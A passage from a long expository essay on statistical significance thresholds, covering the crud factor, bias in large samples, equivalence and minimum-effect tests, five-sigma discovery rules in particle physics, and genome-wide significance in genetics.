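| 57,000 | 45 | 0.008 | 92 percent |

The share of significant pairs rises with the sample size, as expected if most of the true correlations are small but not zero. The comparison is only rough, because the three groups of researchers measured different things. The pairs that were not significant don't show that some true correlations are exactly zero, because a correlation of 0.02 will usually not be significant in a sample of 2,058.

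Some psychologists reply that tiny correlations cause trouble only in very large samples. Meehl thought the background correlations were often too large for this to be reassuring. He imagined a field where two randomly chosen variables have an average correlation of 0.3. If a researcher splits people at the median on one variable, the two halves will differ by about half a standard deviation on the other. With 37 people in each group, which was typical of the journals he checked, a one-sided 5 percent test would detect that difference about 64 percent of the time. If a theory's predicted direction were chosen at random, the test would therefore support the theory about one time in three.

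His answer depends heavily on the background correlation of 0.3. Among the British women, the median size of the significant correlations was 0.08. With a background correlation of that size and 37 people per group, a random guess would succeed only about 8 percent of the time, not far above the nominal 5 percent. In small studies, random guesses therefore succeed much less often in some fields than in others. In very large studies, the success rate is close to Meehl's prediction of about 50 percent. Niels Waller tested this prediction in 2004 with questionnaires from 81,485 people. He had a computer guess at random whether men or women would agree more with each item. *Everything Is Correlated* reports that 46 percent of the guesses received significant support.

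### Experiments where the null may be true

All these correlations come from observational data. Random assignment breaks the link between the treatment and participants' existing characteristics. In 1967 Meehl expected the null hypothesis to be false in experiments too. He confidently predicted that, in a large enough sample, people who had just eaten would differ in naming colours from people who had fasted for ten hours. By 1990 he had narrowed the claim to exclude pure experiments, although Lykken thought this too cautious.

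William Oakes had argued for that exemption in 1975. His example was an American education study that gave 13,000 pupils two hours a day of special teaching in reading and mathematics and compared them with 10,000 others. The two groups' gains did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against a large effect, but it cannot show that the effect was exactly zero. Even if every pupil's result were independent, the study would have had 80 percent power only for effects of about 0.04 standard deviations or more.

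Lakens made a more direct comparison with data from 6,344 people in a set of psychology experiments. One experiment had randomly given people a high or a low number before asking them to estimate a quantity. These two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten unrelated measures, whereas men and women differed significantly on seven of the ten.

This is strong evidence that random assignment removes the crud factor, but weaker evidence that the effects are exactly zero, because the study would have missed most effects smaller than about 0.07 standard deviations. If the number had no effect on any of the measures, and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still have been 40 percent.

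Some exact nulls are supported by more than a non-significant result. Genes on different chromosomes pass to offspring independently, as in Lindley's example. Gelman says he has never met a true null in his own work on social science and public health, but he accepts that zero effects are plausible in some genetic studies and in research on extrasensory perception. If nobody can read minds, people who guess hidden cards will do exactly as well as chance. The statistician I. J. Good doubted even this in 1950, because experimenters may be unable to make the probabilities exactly equal, as the theory requires.

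### Other defences of the point null

*In Praise of the Null Hypothesis Statistical Test* (Hagen, 1997) responds to the psychologist Jacob Cohen's claim that the null hypothesis is always false. According to Lakens, Hagen explains that an observed difference may shrink as the data accumulate and never become significant. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial of 100 patients shows an average fall of 1 mmHg, which gives a z-value of 1. The same fall in 400 patients would be significant, but the typical chance difference in a trial of that size is only 0.5 mmHg, and with 10,000 patients it is 0.1 mmHg. The typical z-value therefore stays at about 1. Samples almost always show some difference, so a difference in a sample is not by itself evidence of a difference in the population.

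Mayo argues that even if a test would detect any discrepancy, however small, in a large enough sample, it doesn't follow that a discrepancy exists. She thinks researchers should want a test to be sensitive to sample size. Stanley Mulaik and colleagues added in 1997 that scientists know of the crud factor only because they ran significance tests on huge samples. This is a fair defence of testing as a way to find small effects, although estimates with their standard errors would have shown the same correlations.

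A more useful defence is that the null hypothesis only has to be approximately true. If the real effect is 0.001σ, a 5 percent test rejects the null in 5.1 percent of trials with 10,000 patients, which is close to the nominal rate. With a million patients it rejects in 17 percent, and with 16 million in 98 percent. Zero is a good enough approximation when the effect is small compared with the standard error. The point null may therefore be a perfectly good model for most small experiments with random assignment, though it can be a bad model when the same drug is studied in a national database.

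### Large samples also detect bias

A significant result can also come from a flaw in the study. If the flaw shifts the average by *b*, it adds √n × *b*/σ to the z-value, and this term grows with the sample size just as the term for a real effect does. Suppose the drug does nothing, but the nurses know who took it and record blood pressures that are 0.5 mmHg too low on average. The result will then be significant 17 percent of the time with 400 patients and 98 percent of the time with 6,400. A drug that truly lowers blood pressure by 0.5 mmHg would produce the same percentages, so one cannot tell from the p-value whether the drug works or the measurements are biased.

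The largest American surveys of COVID-19 vaccination had errors far larger than their sample sizes would suggest. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues showed in 2021 that a survey of Facebook users overestimated the share of adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points. It had about 250,000 responses a week, and the usual margin of error for a random sample of that size would be about 0.2 points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks was 14 points too high. An online panel of only about 1,000 people a week, designed more carefully to be representative, gave reliable estimates. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey could be no more accurate than a random sample of about 10 people.

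In observational research, the crud factor is a source of bias in estimating what causes what. Davey Smith and colleagues found 15 social and behavioural risk factors with weak links to both vitamin C levels and heart disease. Together these could make vitamin C look strongly protective, with the odds of heart disease about 40 percent lower in the top quarter of vitamin C levels than in the bottom quarter. Randomised trials of vitamin supplements have generally not confirmed such benefits.

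*The Certainty Bound* (2026) works out what this does to a whole field as samples grow. Suppose researchers test 1,100 possible causes, of which 100 are real. With very large samples, no bias and a 5 percent level, they will find all 100 real causes and about 50 false ones, so 67 percent of their discoveries will be true. Now suppose that confounding (other factors affecting both the supposed cause and the outcome) pushes every estimate in the direction the researchers are looking for. If this bias does not shrink as the samples grow, all 1,100 tests will eventually be significant, and only 9 percent of the discoveries will be true. This is the same as the share of real causes among the 1,100 candidates before anyone collected data, so the tests will not have helped the researchers identify the real ones.

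This result describes the limit as samples grow, and *The Certainty Bound* does not claim that all observational research is this bad in practice. But it shows that lowering the significance threshold as the sample grows does not protect against bias. With a million observations, a bias of 0.05σ produces a z-value of about 50, while the rule that keeps the Bayes factor constant, starting from the 5 percent level at 100 observations, requires only 3.6. The bias would have to shrink faster than the standard error to remain harmless, and collecting more of the same data does not make that happen.

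*The Crud Factor*, an online explainer, suggests comparing a correlation with the typical background correlations in its field instead of with zero. Suppose background correlations are typically about 0.1 in size, and a researcher finds a correlation of 0.1 among 10,000 people. The ordinary z-value is 10, but it falls to about 1 when the spread of the background is added to the sampling error, so the correlation is not unusual. Beyond about 100 people, collecting more data in such a field mostly gives a more precise measurement of the background. If a direct causal link would add only about as much correlation as the background does, any rule based on the correlation alone will be wrong at least 31 percent of the time. Random assignment avoids this limit because it removes the background, which no choice of threshold can do.

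### What this means for a fixed threshold

If no effect were ever exactly zero, the usual reason for the 5 percent level would disappear. The level limits how often researchers reject true null hypotheses, and there would be none to reject. The weighted cost ratio k includes the prior probability of the null, so k would be zero, and the best rule would be to reject every time without collecting any data. L. J. Savage made this point in 1954 when he asked what experience could dissuade someone from rejecting a hypothesis if rejecting it caused a loss only when it was exactly true.

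If no null hypothesis is exactly true, researchers who use significance tests must be trying to avoid some mistake other than rejecting a true null, possibly getting the direction of an effect wrong. Tukey wrote in 1991 that it is foolish to ask whether two treatments have different effects, because they always do "in some decimal place", and that researchers should ask whether they can tell which effect is larger. A fixed threshold protects well against errors of direction. A two-sided 5 percent test with no bias names the wrong direction at most 2.5 percent of the time, however large the sample, and Rice and Krakauer's loss function gives a reason to keep the level constant.

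The other candidate is acting on an effect that is too small to matter, and here the theorem alone shows that a fixed threshold fails. No matter how many effects are exactly zero, a nonzero but medically useless effect will be significant in a large enough trial. Researchers with large samples have long made exceptions for this reason. In 1984 the sociologists David Grusky and Robert Hauser kept a model that accounted for 99.7 percent of the pattern in their data, although the standard test decisively rejected it. They judged that what the model missed was too small to matter, and the significance level could not help them decide that.

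When an effect of zero or nearly zero is plausible, as in many experiments with random assignment, the 5 percent level limits false positives, though it can still be a poor compromise in a large trial. In observational research, bias can push the false-positive rate for causal claims far above 5 percent, and the rate can rise as the sample grows. A researcher therefore has to judge how large the bias might be before treating any significance level, fixed or sliding, as the false-positive rate.

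## Whether testing against a smallest effect of interest solves the problem

If large samples make trivial effects significant, researchers could test for effects large enough to matter. Hodges and Lehmann (1954), in *Testing the Approximate Validity of Statistical Hypotheses*, distinguished statistical significance from "material significance" and modified several standard tests accordingly, including the chi-squared test Berkson had complained about. According to Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, they suggested that researchers specify "the smallest difference of practical interest" and test whether two means differ by more than that. The null hypothesis is then a range of values around zero instead of a single point. The edge of the range is called the margin.

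### Testing whether an effect is large enough

Suppose doctors decide that an average fall in blood pressure of 0.1σ (1 mmHg) or less is not worth a prescription. The null hypothesis is now that the true fall is at most 0.1σ. A one-sided 5 percent test rejects it when the sample mean is more than 1.645 standard errors above the margin:

x̄ > 0.1σ + 1.645σ/√n

The second term allows for sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows, but the first stays the same. Kevin Murphy and Brett Myors introduced this procedure to psychology in 1999 as the minimum-effect test. The last four columns of the table give the chance of a significant result.

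| Sample size | Sample mean needed to pass the 1 mmHg margin | True fall 0.5 mmHg, tested against zero | True fall 0.5 mmHg, tested against 1 mmHg | True fall 1.1 mmHg, tested against 1 mmHg | True fall 2 mmHg, tested against 1 mmHg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.64 mmHg | 13 percent | 1.6 percent | 6 percent | 26 percent |
| 1,600 | 1.41 mmHg | 64 percent | 0.01 percent | 11 percent | 99 percent |
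| 10,000 | 1.16 mmHg | Almost 100 percent | Almost zero | 26 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| 62,000 | 1.07 mmHg | Almost 100 percent | Almost zero | 80 percent | Almost 100 percent |

With a large enough sample, a test against zero will detect a true fall of 0.5 mmHg. The minimum-effect test will almost never wrongly classify such a fall as important, and this error becomes rarer as the sample grows. The margin gives the same protection when a drug is useless but measurement bias makes it appear to lower blood pressure by 0.5 mmHg.

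The test needs very large samples to detect effects just above the margin. For 80 percent power, the true effect has to be about 2.49 standard errors above the margin. An effect of 0.11σ is only 0.01σ above the margin, so √*n* has to be about 249 and *n* about 62,000. For an effect of 0.2σ, 618 patients are enough, but that is still four times as many as a one-sided test against zero needs.

No better test could avoid this difficulty. *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (Hait, 2026) derives a lower limit on the error rates of any method for telling effects slightly below a margin from effects slightly above it. The limit depends on the ratio of the margin to the standard error. With 10,000 patients, any method for telling falls of at most 0.9 mmHg from falls of at least 1.1 mmHg has two worst-case error rates that add up to at least 32 percent. With 62,000 patients,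 the limit is about 1 percent. But mistaking a fall of 1.1 mmHg for one of 0.9 mmHg does patients little harm, so it would rarely be worth enlarging a trial to prevent it.

Hait also shows that with larger samples, a significant difference from zero can be a worse guide to whether an effect matters. Suppose the true effects of many drugs follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 mmHg, so that 68 percent of them fall within the margin on either side of zero. With an ordinary two-sided 5 percent test, about 59 percent of the significant results in trials of 10 patients come from drugs with these negligible effects, because significance in such small trials is mostly luck. The share is 32 percent in trials of 200, but 62 percent in trials of 10,000, where nearly every drug has a significant result.

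### Showing that an effect is negligible

A result that does not pass the margin could mean that the effect is small or that the trial had too few participants. To show that the effect is small, researchers use an equivalence test, which reverses the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least 1 mmHg in either direction, and researchers try to reject it.

The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. One tests whether the sample mean is significantly below +1 mmHg, and the other tests whether it is significantly above −1 mmHg. The researcher calls the effect negligible only if both are significant at the 5 percent level. The chance of doing so wrongly is at most 5 percent even with two tests, because the true effect can be beyond only one of the margins. The test against that margin wrongly rejects at most 5 percent of the time, and requiring the other test to reject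 as well cannot raise that figure.

Both tests reject exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval, which runs 1.645 standard errors either side of the sample mean, lies entirely between the margins. With 270 patients or fewer, the interval is too wide to fit, so the trial cannot show that the effect is negligible even if the sample mean is zero. The trial needs about 860 patients to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the effect is negligible when the drug does nothing.

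The same interval also gives the results of the minimum-effect test and a one-sided test against zero. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent reforms in statistical practice, distinguishes five patterns that can arise when researchers combine these tests. They could look like this in the blood-pressure example.

| Patients | Average fall | 90 percent interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
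| 100 | 1.0 mmHg | −0.6 to 2.6 | The trial settles neither question |
| 400 | 1.2 mmHg | 0.4 to 2.0 | The drug works, but perhaps not well enough to matter |
| 1,600 | 2.0 mmHg | 1.6 to 2.4 | The drug works well enough to matter |
| 10,000 | 0.5 mmHg | 0.34 to 0.66 | The drug works, but the effect is negligible |
| 10,000 | 0.1 mmHg | −0.06 to 0.26 | Any effect is negligible |

The first and last trials both fail to reject a zero effect, but they justify very different conclusions. For this reason, *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative* recommends always reporting an interval.

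An effect can be both significantly different from zero and significantly smaller than the smallest effect of interest. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example in which researchers tire one group of people by making them carry heavy boxes, and want to check that this has not changed their mood. They decide that a difference of less than half a point on the mood scale is too small to matter. The observed difference is 0.32 points. With 15 people per group, the result is inconclusive. With 200 per group and the same averages, the p-value is 0.003 in the test against zero and 0.048 in the equivalence test, so carrying the boxes did affect people's mood, but not by enough to matter.

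### Requiring a large estimate as well as significance

A less demanding alternative is to keep the test against zero and also require the estimate to be large enough to matter. In *Relevant significance?*, the statistician Stephen Senn (2025) warned that this can ruin a well-planned trial. He said that many distinguished commentators had confused the difference researchers would be happy to find with the larger difference they would not like to miss.

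In his example, the difference researchers would not want to miss is 1. For 80 percent power in a two-sided 5 percent test, this difference has to equal 2.8 standard errors, so they plan for a standard error of 1/2.8, or 0.357. An estimate above 0.7 is then significant. If the researchers also require an estimate of at least 1, and the true effect is exactly 1, the probability of success drops from 80 to 50 percent, because half of all trials will fall short by chance.

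Senn's solution is to judge the estimate against the difference researchers would be happy to find. If that difference is 0.7, every significant result in a trial with the planned standard error is also large enough, and the probability of success is 80 percent again. Mayo objected in the comments that people might take an estimate of 0.7 as evidence that the true effect is that large. The 95 percent interval around such an estimate runs from about 0 to 1.4. Senn had already made Mayo's point and offered 0.7 only as a standard for the observed difference.

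A minimum-effect test would provide the evidence Mayo wants, but it would require about 11 times as many patients as Senn's original trial. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that the effect exceeds 0.7 when it is really 1, researchers would need a standard error small enough that the difference of 0.3 equals 2.8 standard errors. Senn added that he was no great fan of conventional power calculations, because they leave out cost, "whether measured in money or human suffering".

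### The significance level at the margin

A minimum-effect test still requires a significance level. With 100 patients, the choice of level matters a great deal, because the sample mean has to exceed 1 mmHg at the 50 percent level, 2.6 mmHg at the 5 percent level and 3.3 mmHg at the 1 percent level. With 10,000 patients, the three cutoffs are 1, 1.16 and 1.23 mmHg, so the choice of margin matters much more than the choice of level.

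Keeping the level at 5 percent for every sample size is easier to defend here than in a test against zero, since a doctor cares more about whether the effect is above the margin than whether it is above zero. As in Gelman's example of a company that cares only about being right, a 5 percent level suits someone with a flat prior who thinks that recommending an inadequate drug is 19 times as bad as rejecting an adequate one. But choosing a margin does not determine that ratio. A cheap, safe drug for a condition with no other treatment might justify a ratio close to 1.

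Lindley thought this way of counting losses was itself unrealistic. In *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials* (1998), he considered trials that compare a generic drug with the brand-name original, where a regulator sets the margin. He showed that two one-sided tests imply a loss that jumps at the margin. Under that loss, calling the drugs equivalent is an extremely serious error if their difference is just over the margin, and failing to call them equivalent is a serious error if it is just under.

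Lindley compared this with a loss that changes smoothly and is zero at the margin. In both versions, accepting a very different drug is 19 times as bad as rejecting an identical one. When the standard error is a fifth of the margin, the generic passes the two one-sided tests only if the observed difference is within about two thirds of the margin. With the smooth loss, the limit is 98 percent of the margin. Lindley suspected that his smooth curve changed too slowly and that something in between would be better, but he left the choice to the companies and regulators making the decision.

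The shape of the loss matters for the blood-pressure drug too. Suppose the loss from a wrong decision is proportional to how far the true fall is from 1 mmHg. With a flat prior, the 5 percent level is then right only for someone who thinks each mmHg of shortfall in a drug they prescribe is about 80 times as bad as each mmHg of extra benefit missed by not prescribing it. Someone who weights the two equally should use the 50 percent level, as in Manski's empirical success rule.

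### How researchers justify a margin

The margin usually comes from a value judgment as well. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) describes a practically significant effect as one large enough to justify putting the treatment into use. Deciding how large that is means comparing the benefits with the costs. If each fall of 1 mmHg is worth £20 a year to a patient and the drug costs £20 a year, the margin is 1 mmHg. If a generic version costs £4, the margin drops to 0.2 mmHg, although the drug's effect is the same. At the margin, prescribing and not prescribing are equally good, so a researcher who sets one has already stated part of a utility function.

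Psychologists who justify their margins may weigh costs and benefits, rely on a consensus of experts, or look for the smallest change on a scale at which people report feeling better or worse. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?* (Riesthuis and Cribbie, 2025) gives the example of a study of whether alcohol impairs eyewitnesses' memory. The researchers could set the margin at one correctly remembered detail, because a smaller difference might not matter in a legal case.

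Researchers can set some margins without a utility function. If a theory predicts that an effect will fall within a certain range, they can test against the ends of that range. In correlational research, some psychologists test whether a correlation exceeds 0.1 to guard against the crud factor, the weak correlations found between most variables. A correlation that passes this test might still be of no use to a doctor or a school.

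Many researchers do not justify the margin they test against. Riesthuis and Cribbie cite a 2024 review by Marshall and colleagues, in which only 23 of 122 psychological studies that used equivalence tests justified the margin. In Riesthuis and Cribbie's own review of about 40 articles with minimum-effect tests, good justifications were often missing. Some researchers had set the margin after collecting the data, and others did not make clear when they had set it.

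A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the data can pick one that supports almost any conclusion. In the trial of 10,000 patients with an average fall of 0.5 mmHg, a researcher could choose a margin of 0.3 mmHg and call the effect important, or choose 0.7 mmHg and call it negligible. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* recommends choosing and justifying the margin before seeing the data. This prevents the manipulation, but a margin chosen in advance can still be arbitrary.

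### When nobody can name a margin

One response is to set the margin at the smallest effect that the test can detect with a chosen power. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) proposes this for tests of whether two probability distributions are nearly the same, where the distance between them may have no familiar unit.

This tells users how small a difference the test can detect, but it makes the margin depend on the sample size again. For the blood-pressure drug, a similar rule requiring an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence when the drug does nothing would set the margin at 2.9 mmHg for 100 patients and 0.29 mmHg for 10,000. A fall of 1 mmHg would then count as negligible in the small trial and important in the large one. Hait's limit also implies that if the margin shrinks in proportion to the standard error, the error rates near the margin never go to zero, however many patients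 take part.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, propose reporting the smallest margin that the data can support instead of testing against a fixed one. This margin is an upper confidence limit for the size of the effect. In the trial of 10,000 patients with an average fall of 0.5 mmHg, the researchers would report with 95 percent confidence that the true fall is less than 0.66 mmHg. A doctor who needs a fall of at least 1 mmHg can then rule the drug out, while one who would accept 0.4 mmHg cannot.

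They show that a decision-maker needs nothing beyond the result of a test at a fixed margin if the loss depends only on which side of that margin the true effect lies. They argue that if many decisions were like that, researchers would find margins easier to choose. The reported limit is useful for a wider range of decisions. For example, a regulator might be setting a safe daily intake for a food that contains a substance that is more harmful at higher concentrations. If the regulator calculates the harm at the upper limit for the concentration, the true harm will exceed that figure at most 5 percent of the time, whatever intake it chooses.

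Critics have objected that this is not a proper test. Harlan Campbell and Paul Gustafson pointed out in 2021 that the data always reject the hypothesis that the effect is beyond the reported margin, because the researcher chose the margin to ensure that rejection. Koobs and Koning reply that people should judge a method by how well it supports decisions, and that a valid limit is no less rigorous than a test. Their reply succeeds as long as readers treat the margin as a limit on the effect, not as proof that the effect is negligible.

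Someone still has to choose the confidence level, and choosing it after seeing the limits causes the same problem as choosing a significance level after seeing the data. Koobs and Koning again solve this with e-values, using them to construct limits that are valid for every level at once. Each reader can then weigh a tighter limit against a higher risk of error, and the researchers don't have to specify the smallest effect that matters.

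## How physics, genetics, drug regulation and online experiments set thresholds

Particle physicists, geneticists, drug regulators and web companies all use significance tests, but their thresholds already depend heavily on context. The strictest is a million times lower than the 5 percent level. Genetics is also an example of what happened when a field changed its threshold.

### Five sigma in particle physics

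At a collider such as CERN's Large Hadron Collider, physicists look for new particles by counting how many collisions produce each value of mass. Known processes give a smooth curve, and a new particle adds a bump. By convention, physicists claim a discovery only if the bump has a z-value of at least 5, called five sigma. At any one mass, the known processes alone would produce such a bump about once in 3.5 million experiments, a one-sided p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

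In *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) trace the five-sigma rule to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that his field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone should then give about 135 bumps of three sigma and 3 of four sigma every year, but one of five sigma only about every 35 years. Physicists were also bad at recognising chance bumps by eye. A colleague of Luis Alvarez at Berkeley wrote a program that hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred graphs simulated without a new particle. The first physicist to try it picked out two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed his own.

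Five sigma was therefore mainly a rough correction for looking in many places, as the physicist Robert Cousins explains in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013). Physicists can now calculate that correction for a single search. When the ATLAS experiment announced the Higgs boson in 2012, the bump in its data had a significance of 5.9 sigma at the mass where it appeared. A bump that large was about 100 times as likely to arise by chance somewhere in the range the team had searched than at that one mass, which reduced the significance to 5.1 sigma.

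Few teams correct for all the other graphs that they and their colleagues examined. Chekanov and Weik (2026), in *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data*, simulated searches of 28 independent graphs and found that a five-sigma bump in any of them amounts to only 2.5 to 2.8 sigma overall. With 280 graphs it amounts to about 1.5 sigma, or a p-value of 7 percent, which is above the 5 percent threshold common in psychology. Real graphs are correlated, so these figures overstate the correction for a given number of graphs, but physicists at the collider have examined far more than 28.

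The five-sigma threshold also guards against measurement errors. Suppose a result depends mainly on a systematic error, such as an uncertain detector calibration. Lyons (2013) points out in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* that if the true error is twice the physicists' estimate, their five-sigma result is really 2.5 sigma, and its p-value is about 20,000 times larger. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) gives two examples of claims that later disappeared, a pentaquark (a particle made of five quarks) at 4.6 sigma in 2003 and an excess of photon pairs at 3.9 sigma in 2015. Even five sigma is not always enough. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light, at about six sigma, and the main cause was a badly connected optical cable.

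The threshold also depends on how much harm an error would do. Grosso and colleagues call a false discovery "scientifically catastrophic", because theorists and experimenters would reorganise their work around a particle that does not exist. When physicists rule out a particle at a given mass, they use the 5 percent level, since someone can still find a wrongly excluded particle. The threshold for announcing a particle is therefore about 170,000 times stricter than the threshold for excluding one. Part of the difference comes from the number of places physicists look for a particle, which matters less for exclusions because a particle has only one mass.

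### Physicists who want the threshold to vary

Lyons thinks that a single threshold for every discovery is "far too blunt a tool". He suggested different ones for different claims, including these:

| Claim | Surprise | Impact | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | None | Low | 3 sigma |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Very high | 5 sigma |
| Supersymmetric particles | High | Very high | 7 sigma |
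| Gravitational waves | None | High | 7 sigma |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | Enormous | Above 8 sigma |

The weighted cost ratio *k* is higher for a surprising claim, because its prior probability is low, and for an important one, because a mistake about it does more harm. Lyons's table is therefore close to an informal decision analysis. He also considered how uncertain the measurements are and how many places there are to look for an effect. Gravitational waves get a high threshold, even though physicists expected them, because they can arrive at any time and in many forms. Lyons finds it illogical to hold an experiment that measures one number to a stricter threshold because other experiments search widely.

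Lyons also shows that the evidence a five-sigma result provides depends on the sample size. Suppose known processes are expected to produce 1 event, and a proposed particle would raise that to 10. If physicists see 10 events, the result is 5.2 sigma and favours the particle by more than a million to one. With ten times as much data, the expected counts become 10 and 100. If physicists then see 31 events, the result is 5.3 sigma, but it favours the known processes by about 120 million to one. Lyons concludes that the threshold should get stricter as data accumulate, but he sees no obvious way to do this.

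Another common complaint about large samples, that they detect effects too small to matter, has less force in physics. Cousins argues that no departure from a fundamental law is too small to matter. In the late 1970s, physicists at the Stanford accelerator scattered about 10 billion electrons and found a difference of 1 part in 10,000 between electrons spinning in opposite directions. An effect that small wouldn't matter in a medical trial, but this one confirmed a theory of how two of nature's forces are related. The theory's inventors won the Nobel Prize in 1979.

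Cousins thinks experienced physicists informally weigh the p-value, the estimate, their prior beliefs and the consequences of error rather than applying five sigma automatically, although he sees no formal decision theory in the field. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) also questions whether one threshold suits every case. Grosso and colleagues now propose three thresholds, all applied after correction for the places searched. They would require five sigma for new particles or forces, 3.5 sigma for processes that accepted theory already predicts, and three sigma for broad screening, where a positive result only leads to a further experiment. Physicists could adopt these levels without writing down a utility function, but the levels differ because prior probabilities and the consequences of error differ.

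### Genome-wide significance

A genome-wide association study looks for genetic variants that are more common in people with a disease or that are associated with a trait such as height. It tests each variant separately. At the 5 percent level, a million tests of variants with no effect would produce 50,000 false positives.

Geneticists instead limit the chance of even one false positive in the whole study to 5 percent. That chance is at most the number of tests times the significance level, so they divide 0.05 by the number of tests, a method called the Bonferroni correction. People inherit neighbouring variants together, which means that tests of neighbours largely repeat each other and should not all count. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* uses an estimate that testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters is equivalent to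 150 independent tests in people of European descent. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6,000 such stretches, which makes 900,000 tests. Rounding up to a million gives

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

*Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits this threshold to the geneticists Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas. Other estimates differ slightly. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, got 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ from British data. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* counted 431,896 independent tests, which gave a threshold of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

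The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium reached a looser threshold in 2007 by another route, which Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016) describe in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*. The odds that a significant result is correct are

prior odds × power / significance level

The consortium put the prior odds that any one variant was associated with disease at 1 to 100,000 and the power at 50 percent, and it wanted odds of 10 to 1 that a significant result was correct. This requires a significance threshold of 0.00001 × 0.5 / 10, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. The consortium found 21 associations, and other researchers replicated virtually all of them.

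Some geneticists also vary the threshold within a study. *Genetic architecture of band neutrophil fraction in Iceland*, a study of white blood cells, tested 34 million variants. Those most likely to disrupt a gene needed a p-value below 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and the least likely needed one below 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The expected number of false positives across all the variants still added up to 0.05.

### Replication before and after

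Before genome-wide studies, researchers usually tested a few variants in genes they already suspected. The review *Major Depressive Disorder* counts more than 1,500 depression studies of over 200 such genes. Most had too few participants, and their findings conflicted and failed to replicate. Border and colleagues later examined 18 of the most popular genes in a well-powered study and found little evidence that any affected depression, as *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* recounts.

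Genome-wide results have held up much better. *LabWAS*, which used the results of hospital laboratory tests, replicated 982 of 1,313 published associations, or 75 percent. *Efficient Replication of over 180 Genetic Associations with Self-Reported Medical Data* reports a set of 93 replications, compared with about 133 expected from the sample sizes if every published effect was accurate. *Replication of Known and Identification of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets* (Tkachenko, Changalidis and colleagues, 2024) found that British and Finnish databases shared only 9.5 percent of 37,148 associated variants. That figure measures overlap rather than replication, because a real association can easily reach the threshold in one database and just miss it in the other.

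Geneticists changed more than the threshold. Genome-wide data allow researchers to correct for ancestry differences, which *Robust Findings From 25 Years of PTSD Genetics Research* says is impossible with candidate-gene data alone. *Genetic risk factors of ME/CFS* quotes leading geneticists who blamed the earlier failures on low power, neglected bias and lax thresholds.

A strict threshold would have stopped most of the false claims about candidate genes, but small studies would still have missed the real associations. Geneticists solved that by pooling data. The 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold is a million times stricter than the 5 percent one, but a study needs only about five times as many people to have 80 percent power for the same effect, so the stricter threshold was practical for a field that could combine its samples.

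Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, asked whether geneticists could now relax the threshold. In their simulations, relaxing it to 5 × 10⁻⁷ produced extra findings, of which 18 percent were false in samples of about 20,000 and 8 percent in samples above 120,000. They recommend the stricter threshold for modest samples, or when each finding will lead to expensive work such as creating animal models. They consider the looser threshold reasonable for large studies with cheap follow-up.

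This advice takes costs into account, but it would loosen the threshold in larger samples, whereas most critics of fixed thresholds want it stricter. The formula behind the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox can explain the difference. At a z-value of 5, the evidence against the null hypothesis gets stronger as the sample grows, until a typical real effect is about 5 standard errors, and then gets weaker. Genetic effects are so small that many of these studies have probably not reached that point.

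### Thresholds or checks

Benjamin and colleagues praised geneticists' strict thresholds when they proposed the 0.005 level for other fields. Naimi (2026) replies in *Applied Statistics Requires Scientific Context* that low thresholds worked in genetics and particle physics mainly because of the checks around them. A p-value measures how far the data depart from a set of assumptions, of which the null hypothesis is only one. A tiny p-value may therefore mean that blinding failed or that an instrument was faulty. Geneticists check the quality of their genotyping, replicate associations in other groups of people and sometimes edit the genes involved. Physicists spend years calibrating detectors, hide the results from themselves until they have settled the analysis, and compare independent experiments.

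The neutrino result supports Naimi, because it passed the threshold easily and only further checks exposed the error. But he does not compare fields that had the checks with fields that had the thresholds, so we cannot tell from his evidence which contributed more. The checks and the thresholds probably depended on each other. In genetics, for example, the checks would hardly have been feasible without a strict threshold, since nobody could edit genes to investigate 50,000 false positives.

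Naimi's other examples are two drug trials that both used the 5 percent level, although a false positive would have been much worse in one than in the other. The first tested low-dose aspirin in women who had lost a pregnancy. Aspirin is cheap, its risks are well known, and doctors were already prescribing it for this purpose. Naimi calculates that enrolling 200 fewer participants would have saved about $1.6 million of the trial's $10 million. Raising the level from 5 to about 8.5 percent would have allowed that reduction without losing power, according to the usual sample-size formula.

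The second trial tested tofacitinib, a drug for a form of arthritis of the spine. Naimi would have wanted a stricter significance threshold because the drug belongs to a newer class whose known risks include serious infections and cancer. He also suspects that some patients could tell from the side effects that they were taking the drug. Because patients themselves reported whether they felt better, this could have biased the results, and a stricter threshold would not correct for that bias.

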